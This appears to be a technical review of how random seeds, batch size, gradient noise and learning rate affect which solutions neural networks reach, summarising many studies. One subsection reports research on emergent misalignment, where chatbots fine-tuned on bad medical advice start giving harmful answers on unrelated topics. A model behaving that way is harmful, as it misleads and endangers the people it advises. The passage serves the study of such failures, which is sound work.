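Most people train a network with standard settings and a random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. They don't train it on random labels first or stop as soon as it has memorised an arithmetic table. If solutions of very different quality were all easy to reach with standard settings, some seeds should produce better models than others.

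Models with equal training loss appear at first to differ on new data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths, changing only the random seed between runs of the same length. With the longest training, 64 epochs, average test accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, a gap larger than many published improvements.

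To test whether the highest-scoring networks were actually better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. A better network should do well on both. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. If accuracy follows a bell curve, they would have been about a quarter of a point better than average on the first half. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Choosing a seed by its test accuracy would therefore have gained almost nothing on new images.

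After only 4 epochs, by contrast, networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other, so there were real differences in quality at that stage. These differences mostly disappeared with further training.

Jordan also estimated how much the true error rate, meaning the error rate on an unlimited supply of similar images, varies between runs. Suppose that an image that 36% of runs get right has a 36% chance of being classified correctly in any new run, regardless of what happens on the other images. This randomness alone would give test accuracy a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points. The actual figure was 0.149. Variances add, so the true error rate has a standard deviation of only about √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points. Jordan found about the same for ImageNet.

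The runs still reached different functions. Of the runs, 36.2% classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors on these two images were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. Two networks can thus make many of their errors on different images and still have the same error rate, because the differences cancel out in the average.

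The result is strong evidence that with good standard settings, the seed hardly affects test error. It can't rule out differences between settings, because every run used the same learning rate, batch size and regularisation. Regularisation may matter in particular, given what Liu and colleagues found. Jordan compared removing data augmentation with removing 80% of the training images. Both lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance in test accuracy was 3.5 times as high without augmentation as with fewer images.

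One of the two exceptions was BERT-large, a language model that had already been trained and was then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a new task. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a paraphrase task, its true error rate had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller BERT-base. Jordan attributes the larger spread to unstable training. Unstable runs may not fit the training data equally well, so they are weak evidence about solutions that do.

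The other exception was distribution shift, when the test data differ in kind from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs. Their true error rates had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

### Distribution shift and BERT

Distribution shift can reveal differences between solutions that an ordinary test misses. In the model with two weights, the solutions (1, 2) and (5, 0) give the same output on the training input (1, 2) and on every multiple of it, so they would score identically on a test set of such multiples. Their outputs differ only on inputs in other directions, such as (1, 0).

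McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a large effect of this kind in language. They fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for training networks to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

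On new MNLI examples, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a dataset for detecting networks that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such examples, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

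The average score was 19%, and guessing would have scored 50%, so most of the networks relied on the shortcut to some extent, and even the best one didn't do well. Scores also varied widely on sentences with prepositional phrases, from 4% to 76%. Changing the seed made little difference on passive sentences, such as "the senators were helped by the managers", where every network scored 4% or less.

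McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that BERT is about equally likely to reach, so small chance differences in training determine where it ends up. They didn't examine the loss surface, and three epochs of fine-tuning may not end at a minimum. Their evidence would fit equally well if the networks had stopped at different points in one broad region.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss on new MNLI examples along straight lines between the same 100 networks. They compared the five networks that did best on the HANS examples about word overlap with the five that did worst. The loss stayed low between two good networks and between two bad ones, but rose to a barrier between a good network and a bad one.

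Juneja and colleagues then grouped all the networks by the barriers between them, without using the HANS scores. For each pair, they took the largest barrier on any part of the line between the two networks and treated it as a distance. The networks fell into two clusters, and a network's position relative to these clusters predicted its HANS score well. Networks in the larger cluster took account of sentence structure, although they used other shortcuts. Those in the smaller cluster treated sentences more like unordered collections of words. The researchers also found clusters on a task about duplicate questions, and these clusters predicted how well the networks coped with scrambled word order.

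Longer training didn't generally move a network from one cluster to the other. On the duplicate questions, some networks near the boundary drifted towards the better cluster, but those near the middle of either cluster became more settled there. This makes it less likely that the bad networks just hadn't finished training.

The order of the neurons doesn't seem to explain the barriers. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering that would align the networks and found them already aligned, as you would expect when they all start from the same BERT. A curved path of low loss could still connect two networks that have a barrier on the straight line between them, so "separate basins" may be too strong a description.

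The clusters also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, but all the networks were within 1.2 points of each other. The differences on HANS were more than 50 times as large.

### Language models and data seen once

Image classifiers usually go through the same training set many times, so they can reach a low training loss by memorising it. Large language models learn mainly through pretraining, in which they predict words in an enormous collection of text, and they may train on most of that text only once. The training loss is then measured mostly on text the model has not yet trained on, so two models with the same training loss should predict new text of the same kind about equally well.

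If every batch consists of text the model has never seen, the loss on a batch, measured before the model updates on it, is a fair sample of the loss on new text. Memorising the batch can't lower the training loss later, because the batch won't come back. Two models with the same training loss, measured this way, therefore have the same test loss on text of the same kind, apart from sampling error. A model can't fit its training data perfectly and still do poorly on similar data, as happened in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

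The lowest possible loss is above zero. If "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely to come next, a model does best by giving each a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Two models that reached the lowest possible loss would give the same probabilities for all text of the kind they trained on, so any differences would have to appear on other kinds of text or after further training. Models with equal loss above that level can also differ in individual predictions on the kind of text they trained on, as Jordan's networks did.

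Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested what happens with further training. They trained transformers to fill in missing words in artificial text generated from a random grammar. They could calculate the lowest possible loss for this text, which was 3.196. They then kept each transformer fixed and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations to identify grammatical symbols that had helped to generate the text.

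The comparison used two transformers of the same size. One was trained in the ordinary way, while the other had an additional objective that made its representations less useful without raising the pretraining loss. The comparison also included a "lookup table", a hypothetical model that represents a sentence internally as the exactly correct probabilities for its words.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
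| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the additional objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the best pretraining loss and the worst accuracy on both tasks, so the small differences in loss don't explain the results. The models differed in how they represented the text internally, since all three made nearly the best possible predictions. Networks that make the same predictions have the same test error on the original task, but can still produce different results when someone builds on their internal representations.

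The additional objective was designed to produce a bad model, and nobody would train a lookup table in practice. Ordinary training produced smaller differences. When Liu, Xie and colleagues continued training after the pretraining loss had levelled off, accuracy on the new tasks rose by 1.6 points with the random grammar and by 4.0 points with another kind of artificial text. They needed artificial text because models of real text don't get close enough to the lowest possible loss, so the size of the effect in practical language models is uncertain.

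Studies of random seeds on real text mostly support Jordan's conclusion about averages. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes between 14 and 410 million weights. Each run used about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the size of the whole dataset. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both of the largest model and both with a sudden spike in training loss.

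The models agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ended at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, this would mean two models chose the same answer about 62% of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same models to follow this disagreement during training. They measured how far apart two models' next-token probabilities were. Up to about step 256, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did. For rare words, the models were further apart at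 the end than before training began. The loss fell throughout training, including while the models were moving apart.

Models fine-tuned with different random seeds can also differ on new data. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a set of yes/no questions, accuracy was 85% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two models still disagreed on about 5% of the questions. On some other tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy was much larger, up to 18 points. Five seeds are too few to say much about how often such differences occur.

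All of these models are small compared with current ones. The trend Fehlauer and colleagues found suggests that larger models might differ less, but their largest model had only 410 million weights.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Chatbots fine-tuned on harmful answers about one subject often start giving harmful answers about others too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. As in the BERT result, the training examples fit more than one way of responding to other inputs. For example, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice could be harmful only about medicine or harmful in general.

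In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared narrow misalignment, where a chatbot gives bad advice only about medicine, with general misalignment. They fine-tuned a chatbot on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't reliably confine the bad advice to medicine. When they added enough good advice to prevent general misalignment entirely, the chatbot gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

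Penalising changes to the original chatbot's answers to questions outside medicine worked. With this penalty, the chatbot gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The two solutions therefore behave similarly on the subject of the training data but very differently elsewhere.

The narrow and general solutions don't have equal training loss, however. The general solution had a lower loss on the medical examples, with a smaller change to the model. When Soligo, Turner and colleagues added random noise to the changes, the narrow solution's loss also rose faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the general one, so it was not a minimum of the training loss. No implicit bias is needed to explain why gradient descent reaches the general solution here, because that solution has the lower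 loss.

A chatbot that is harmful about everything fits bad medical advice better than one that is harmful only about medicine. One explanation, from the discussion of the post, is that the narrow chatbot first has to recognise that a question is medical, and rare failures can add a lot to cross-entropy loss. Suppose it usually gives the harmful word a probability of 0.95, but fails to recognise the subject 2% of the time and then gives that word a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is about 0.19. A chatbot that always gives the harmful word a probability of 0.85 has a lower loss, about 0.16, even though its average probability is also lower. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a good language model should rarely fail to recognise a medical question.

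*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested 29 learning-rate schedules for fine-tuning, changing nothing else. None produced a model that was better aligned in general with a similar or lower training loss. This fits the finding that the general solution has the lower loss, but the tests covered only one model and one subject. Soligo, Turner and colleagues needed an explicit penalty to reach their narrow solutions, so changing the schedule may be too weak to reach them.

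## Whether batch size and gradient noise decide which minimum is reached

Keskar and colleagues attributed the lower test accuracy of networks trained with large batches to a lack of gradient noise, but their experiments didn't separate the effect of noise from the effects of the learning rate and the number of steps.

### How much noise a batch adds

For any single weight, each training example has its own gradient, and these gradients vary around their average with some variance σ². The average over a random batch of B examples has a variance of about σ²/B. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) derives a more exact factor to replace 1/B. For N training examples it is 1/B − 1/N, which is zero when the batch is the whole training set.

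SGD multiplies the batch gradient by the learning rate η, so the noise in one step has a variance of η²σ²/B. Over n steps, the variances add up to nη²σ²/B. If the average gradient stays roughly constant, those steps also move the weight by nη times the average gradient. To compare two settings fairly, hold this systematic movement fixed by setting nη = T. Then n = T/η, and the accumulated variance is

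(T/η) × η²σ²/B = Tσ² × η/B

For a given amount of progress, the noise depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. The linear scaling rule keeps this ratio fixed by multiplying the learning rate by k when the batch size is multiplied by k. The square-root rule multiplies the learning rate by √k instead, which keeps the noise in each step the same.

Suppose the average gradient is 1 and the gradients of individual examples have a standard deviation of 8. The table compares batches of 64 and 256.

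| Setting | Batch size | Learning rate | Steps | Examples processed | Systematic movement | Random movement (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small batch | 64 | 0.1 | 40 | 2,560 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Large batch, same learning rate | 256 | 0.1 | 10 | 2,560 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Large batch, linear rule | 256 | 0.4 | 10 | 2,560 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Large batch, square-root rule | 256 | 0.2 | 10 | 2,560 | 2 | 0.32 |
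| Large batch, square-root rule, more steps | 256 | 0.2 | 40 | 10,240 | 8 | 0.63 |

If you increase only the batch size and train for the same number of epochs, the weights move less because there is less gradient noise and there are fewer updates. A poor result could come from too little noise or too little training.

The linear rule assumes that the gradient barely changes over the k small steps that one large step replaces, which can't be true for very large k. If a run uses a learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 128, switching to a batch of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would raise the learning rate to 39 under the linear rule and to about 2 under the square-root rule. Training often diverges at learning rates far below these. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that training diverged for AlexNet, an early image classifier, at the learning rates needed for batches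 above about 2,000.

### More steps or longer steps

Hoffer and colleagues compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for the Wide ResNet). They first trained both for the same number of epochs, so the large batches usually took 1/32 as many steps. For the large batches, they then raised the learning rate by the square-root rule, next computed batch normalisation statistics over groups of 128 images instead of the whole batch, and finally trained for more epochs until the number of steps matched the small-batch runs. They kept each change when adding the next. The table gives the accuracy on held-out images.

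| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | + higher learning rate | + normalisation in groups | + equal number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
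| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

With all three changes, large batches did slightly better than small ones on every network except the Wide ResNet, where they were 0.13 points behind.

Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, but they may still have used too few steps. Hoffer and colleagues found that long training at a high learning rate kept improving the final result even while the error on held-out images stayed level, because the benefit appeared only after they lowered the learning rate.

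They conclude that the number of steps, not the batch size, causes the gap. Noise could still matter, because with the square-root rule and an equal number of steps, a large batch accumulates as much noise as a small one (see the last row of the example). They also tried keeping the original learning rate and multiplying each example's gradient by a random number with an average of 1, which restores the noise without lengthening the average step. This worked about as well as raising the learning rate, which is some evidence that the noise itself helps.

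Hoffer and colleagues' explanation for why the number of steps matters is more speculative. In their experiments, the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. A particle moving randomly over a rugged landscape behaves like this, because it has to cross higher and higher barriers to get further away. If reaching a minimum of width d means travelling a distance of at least d, it takes about eᵈ steps, so wide minima take a long time to reach. However, they also mention later work that found the same logarithmic growth in logistic regression, where the loss has no barriers.

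Large batches don't always need extra steps to match the accuracy of small ones. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images. Following the linear rule, they multiplied the learning rate by 32 when they increased the batch size from 256 to 8,192. The rule's assumption fails at the start of training, when the gradient changes quickly, so they began with a low learning rate and raised it gradually over five epochs. With the number of epochs fixed at 90, the larger batch reduced training from about 450,000 steps to about 14,000. The final accuracy was the same, and the training curves nearly coincided after the first few epochs.

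Accuracy fell rapidly with batches much larger than 8,192. Goyal and colleagues conclude that, on ImageNet at least, the main problem with large batches is that they make optimisation difficult, not that the resulting networks generalise badly. But the linear rule also preserves the noise. Neither their experiment nor that of Hoffer and colleagues shows what happens without the noise.

### Tuning each batch size separately

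A scaling rule starts from a learning rate tuned at one batch size, which favours that batch size. To avoid this, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (*Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, 2019) tuned the learning rate, its schedule and usually the momentum separately for every batch size, in most cases with 100 trials. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a network, a dataset and an optimiser, and counted the steps needed to reach a target error on held-out examples.

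In every workload, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps needed to reach the target. Further increases then reduced the number of steps by less, and eventually not at all. The halving stopped at a batch size of 16 in some workloads and only at 8,192 in others. A larger batch never needed more steps in any workload.

The best learning rate usually rose with the batch size, but it sometimes fell, and neither scaling rule predicted it reliably. The largest batch size that gave the full benefit also depended on the optimiser. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, it was 16 with plain SGD and 256 with a form of momentum. An earlier experiment with the same network found that test accuracy declined beyond a batch size of 16, but it used only plain SGD and a fixed number of epochs.

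Shallue and colleagues argue that differences in tuning and computing budgets explain much of the disagreement in earlier work. With a fixed number of epochs, small batches take more steps and tend to do better, but with a fixed number of steps, large batches process more examples and tend to do better. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they could train until performance had almost stopped improving, which took millions of steps for the smallest batches and thousands of epochs for the largest. The remaining differences between batch sizes were small enough to be due to chance.

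They also identify two problems with the comparison by Keskar and colleagues, who used the same learning rate for both batch sizes and apparently computed batch normalisation over the whole batch. Batch normalisation makes an image's loss depend on the other images it is normalised with, so changing how many images are normalised together changes the loss that SGD minimises.

They found no evidence that large batches are harmful in themselves, but training with very large ones sometimes needed extra regularisation. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 could not reach the target error of 25% with batches above 16,384 until they added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less confident answers. Label smoothing improved the error by up to one percentage point with large batches and made no visible difference with small ones, as you would expect if gradient noise already has a similar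 effect in small batches. Two other possible substitutes for that noise, stronger weight decay and random noise added to the gradients, failed to control the overfitting.

They kept the best of many trials, so the experiment shows that large batches can reach solutions as good as those from small batches, but not that large batches usually do. They treated a batch size at which only one trial reached the target the same as one at which every trial did. They also compared errors on held-out examples without matching the training loss, so small and large batches could still reach different minima that happen to be about equally good.

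### Training on the whole dataset at once

The most direct test is to remove the gradient noise. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computing every gradient over all 50,000 training images. They computed batch normalisation over fixed blocks of images so that it would not reintroduce randomness.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
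| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

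Gradient clipping shortens any step whose gradient exceeds a set length. With longer training and clipping, full-batch training closed about 18 points of the 20-point gap. So most of the gap came from poor optimisation, as Goyal and colleagues had concluded about ImageNet.

With clipping, full-batch training reached a similar training loss to SGD, but removing the noise led to a somewhat worse solution in this case. The error on held-out images was about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD.

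Geiping and colleagues closed this remaining gap by minimising a different quantity:

training loss + (η/4) × average over blocks of ‖gradient of the block‖²

Earlier theoretical work had shown that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises this quantity, with batches in place of blocks. The extra term arises because SGD computes each batch's gradient after the previous batches have moved the weights.

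The average squared gradient of the blocks equals the squared gradient of the whole training set plus the variance between blocks. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient of the whole set is zero, so only the variance is left. For example, if half the blocks have a gradient of 3 for some weight and the other half have −3, the gradients cancel and ordinary full-batch training does not change that weight. The average squared gradient is still 9, so the penalty pushes the weights towards values where the blocks' gradients differ less.

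The penalty favours parameter values at which gradient noise would be small, but it involves no randomness. The experiment therefore shows that noise can be replaced, not that it has no effect, since full-batch training without the penalty did not match SGD. Adding the penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which makes sense if SGD already has the same bias.

The runs in the table still used randomly cropped and flipped images. To remove this randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten fixed, altered copies of every image before training. On this enlarged dataset, full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 95.11%, and SGD reached 95.20%. Without clipping or the penalty, full-batch training reached only 88.44%. On the unaltered images, full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 89.17%, and SGD with a retuned learning rate reached 90.07%.

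Even within SGD, randomness seems less important than computing each step from a small batch of images. When Geiping and colleagues used the same batches in the same order in every epoch, accuracy fell only to 95.25%, and most of this drop seems to come from batch normalisation. Random noise was a poor substitute for small batches. Adding noise to the full gradient under the original settings lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, while multiplying the gradient by random factors raised it to only 79.25%.

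Full-batch training with the penalty is far too slow to be practical, since it makes ten times as many passes through the data as SGD. The evidence comes only from image classifiers on CIFAR-10, though nearly the same settings worked for four other networks.

### Which minima gradient noise favours

If noise affects which solution training reaches, it should be possible to work out which solutions it makes more likely. This is difficult for ordinary SGD because the noise can disappear. Once a model fits every example exactly under squared error, the gradient for each example is zero and SGD stops.

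Theorists have therefore studied label-noise SGD, which slightly changes the labels at random at every step so that the noise never stops. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows how the weights then move near a minimum. In directions where the loss is curved, the noise pushes the weights away and the gradient pulls them back, so they jitter within a distance proportional to the square root of the learning rate. In flat directions nothing pulls them back, so a small systematic effect of the jitter can build up over many steps.

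You can see this effect in the earlier example with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², where every point (a, 1/a) is a minimum. If the error on the current step is e, SGD changes w₁ to w₁ − ηew₂ and w₂ to w₂ − ηew₁. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (w₁² − w₂²)

Without label noise, e becomes zero once the model fits, and w₁² − w₂² stops changing. Label noise keeps e from staying at zero, so the difference keeps shrinking and the weights drift slowly along the valley towards (1, 1), the flattest minimum. If the weights start at (3, ⅓), the learning rate is 0.01 and the noise shifts the label up or down by 0.5, the difference takes roughly 27,000 steps to halve.

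Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved a much more general result in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. They showed that label-noise SGD converges to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The strength of the penalty depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of label noise. Li, Wang and Arora proved a related result the same year. According to *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), they showed that once the loss reaches zero, and in the limit of very small learning rates, label-noise SGD moves along the set of minima in the direction that lowers the trace of the Hessian fastest.

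In the two-weight example, the drift towards (1, 1) can't affect test error, because the predictions stay the same. In matrix factorisation with only some of the measurements, different minima correspond to different matrices, so the drift can affect it. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* reports experiments in which label-noise SGD reached a much lower test loss than ordinary SGD with small batches. This supports the idea that a preference for flatness can help, but also suggests that ordinary batch noise doesn't always provide that preference.

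Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD has no inherent preference for flatness. They start from the same formula as Geiping and colleagues' penalty, which implies that SGD with a small learning rate favours the minima with the smallest gradient fluctuations. They then solve exactly for these minima in deep linear networks (several layers but no activation functions) trained on labels with noise that the network can't fit.

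Both sharpness and fluctuations depend on how strongly each output responds to changes in the weights. Sharpness, measured here by the trace of the Hessian, weights all outputs equally, but fluctuations give more weight to outputs with noisier labels. If the label noise is equally strong in all outputs and uncorrelated between them, minimising one also minimises the other and SGD reaches the flattest minimum; otherwise, it reaches a sharper one.

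For example, suppose a two-layer network has to copy two independent inputs to two outputs, and the label noise has a standard deviation of 1 for the first output and 10 for the second. Each output depends on one weight in each layer, and the two weights have to multiply to 1. At the flattest minimum, all four weights are 1 and the trace is 8. The noise in each output is multiplied by that output's second-layer weight in the first layer's gradient, and by both first-layer weights in the second layer's gradient. Shrinking the first-layer weight for the clean output is therefore the most effective way to reduce the fluctuations, because the larger second-layer weight this requires multiplies only a little noise. The fluctuations are smallest when the first- and second-layer weights are 0.38 and 2.67 for the clean output, and 1.19 and 0.84 for the noisy one. The trace is then 18.7, more than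 twice its lowest value. If the standard deviation of the second output's noise is 100 instead of 10, the trace rises to about 146.

Xu and colleagues say that the earlier theorems about label noise cover only models with a single output, where noise can't be stronger in one output than another. So the earlier theorems don't contradict theirs.

They also trained nonlinear networks, including transformers, and found that more unequal label noise led to sharper solutions. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, it stopped getting sharper, which is good evidence that gradient noise was responsible. They suggest that something similar might happen in language models, because a common word such as "the" is often easy to predict and a noun often isn't, but they haven't shown that this explains sharpness in large models.

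The theory applies to small learning rates and describes where training ends up, but not how long that takes. It also has little bearing on generalisation, because all the minima in the linear model compute the same function as long as the inputs vary in every direction. SGD can therefore reach a flat minimum or a very sharp one with the same test error.

### Batch size in language models

If a language model trains on each piece of text only once, any benefit from the noise of small batches wouldn't appear as a smaller gap between training loss and test loss. Researchers working on batch size in language models mostly study the critical batch size instead, which is the largest batch a model can use before it learns less from the same amount of text.

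Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size for two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. They resumed training from saved checkpoints for 2 billion tokens at various batch sizes, and took the critical batch size to be the largest that didn't raise the loss by more than 0.01. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.

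They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which suits Adam better than scaling it linearly. When noise dominates, Adam divides by a gradient size proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size. Making the batch k times larger therefore already lengthens the steps by a factor of √k, and multiplying the learning rate by √k as well keeps the noise per unit of progress the same.

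A common shortcut estimates the critical batch size from the gradient noise scale, which is the batch size at which the noise is as large as the gradient. Merrill and colleagues found that this estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. The shortcut assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction, and neither assumption holds for language models.

They then trained the smaller model with a batch size that doubled twice, from 1,024 to 4,096 documents, and compared this run with two at fixed batch sizes. The losses below are from the end of a final stage in which the learning rate fell to zero.

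| Batch size | Training loss | Steps saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 throughout | 2.5486 | 0% |
| 1,024, rising to 4,096 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| 4,096 throughout | 2.5506 | 75% |

All three losses are within 0.008 of one another, so the main difference is the number of steps. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on 10.4 billion tokens. With a tuned learning rate, the lowest loss differed by no more than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 at 2 million. The best learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size raised to the power of 0.56, slightly faster than the square-root rule predicts.

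The critical batch size seems to depend more on the amount of training text than on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates it with a formula from earlier experiments, 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a training set of D tokens. This gives about 390,000 tokens when D is 1 billion and about 4.1 million when D is 152 billion. The researchers chose batch sizes safely below these estimates so that batch size would not distort their comparisons.

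Very small batches can also work well. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, in batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. They tuned four optimisers at each batch size, and all did best with the smallest batches. The optimisers also differed least at those sizes, and plain SGD was competitive with Adam.

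Earlier experiments had found that small batches did worse, but they had Adam average the squared gradients over the same number of recent steps at every batch size, which covers much less text when the batches are small. When Marek and colleagues averaged over the same amount of text instead, the disadvantage disappeared. Their best learning rate rose only about threefold between batches of 1 and 1,024. Under the square-root rule, it would have risen 32-fold. It also rose much more slowly than in the 2026 experiment, so neither exponent looks like a general law.

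In their largest test, a model with 1.3 billion weights, plain SGD with a batch size of 1 matched AdamW with a batch size of 512, and Adam with a batch size of 1 did better. But they used AdamW's standard settings without tuning them. When they tuned every optimiser's learning rate on a model with 124 million weights, Adam did about equally well at both batch sizes and SGD did slightly worse.

Marek and colleagues think small batches succeed because they allow more steps for the same amount of text, and because short steps are easier to get right. They don't attribute the success to better minima. They think language model training usually stops far from any minimum, because beyond a certain point it is more efficient to train a larger model than to train the same one for longer. They cite Vyas and colleagues, who argue that gradient noise doesn't bring the same advantages when a model goes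 through its data only once.

These findings are therefore mostly about how many steps, or how much text, a model needs to reach a given loss. The clearest sign of a difference in final quality comes from Merrill and colleagues' question-answering tests. Before the final stage of training, the run with small batches had a slightly higher training loss than the run with large ones (2.606 against 2.596), but it predicted the correct answers better (1.011 bits per byte against 1.057). After the final stage, the gap on these tests was smaller (1.000 against 1.019). Small batches may have led to a more useful solution at about the same training loss, but with only one run of each kind, the difference could also be chance.

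## How the learning rate limits which minima can be reached

The learning rate scales the gradient noise, but it also matters without noise. Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size, so raising the learning rate rules out more minima.

### The stability limit

Close to a minimum, the loss along any one direction is approximately a parabola. If its curvature is c and the weights are a distance x from the minimum, the loss is ½cx² above its lowest value and the gradient is cx. With a learning rate of η, one step changes x to

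x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − ηc. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so c has to be below 2/η.

At a learning rate η of 0.1, the curvature limit is 2/η = 20. If the curvature is 5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. If it is 15, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.5, so it overshoots but still ends closer. If it is 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots and ends further away. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue has to be below 2/η for gradient descent to converge.

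In the rescaling example, where the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² and every point (a, 1/a) is a minimum, the largest eigenvalue is a² + 1/a². At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), where the eigenvalue is 2, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is about 100. Near (10, 0.1), each step multiplies the size of a small error by about nine. The reachable part of the valley runs from about a = 0.22 to a = 4.47. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 raises the limit on this eigenvalue from 20 to 200, so gradient descent can also settle at (10, 0.1).

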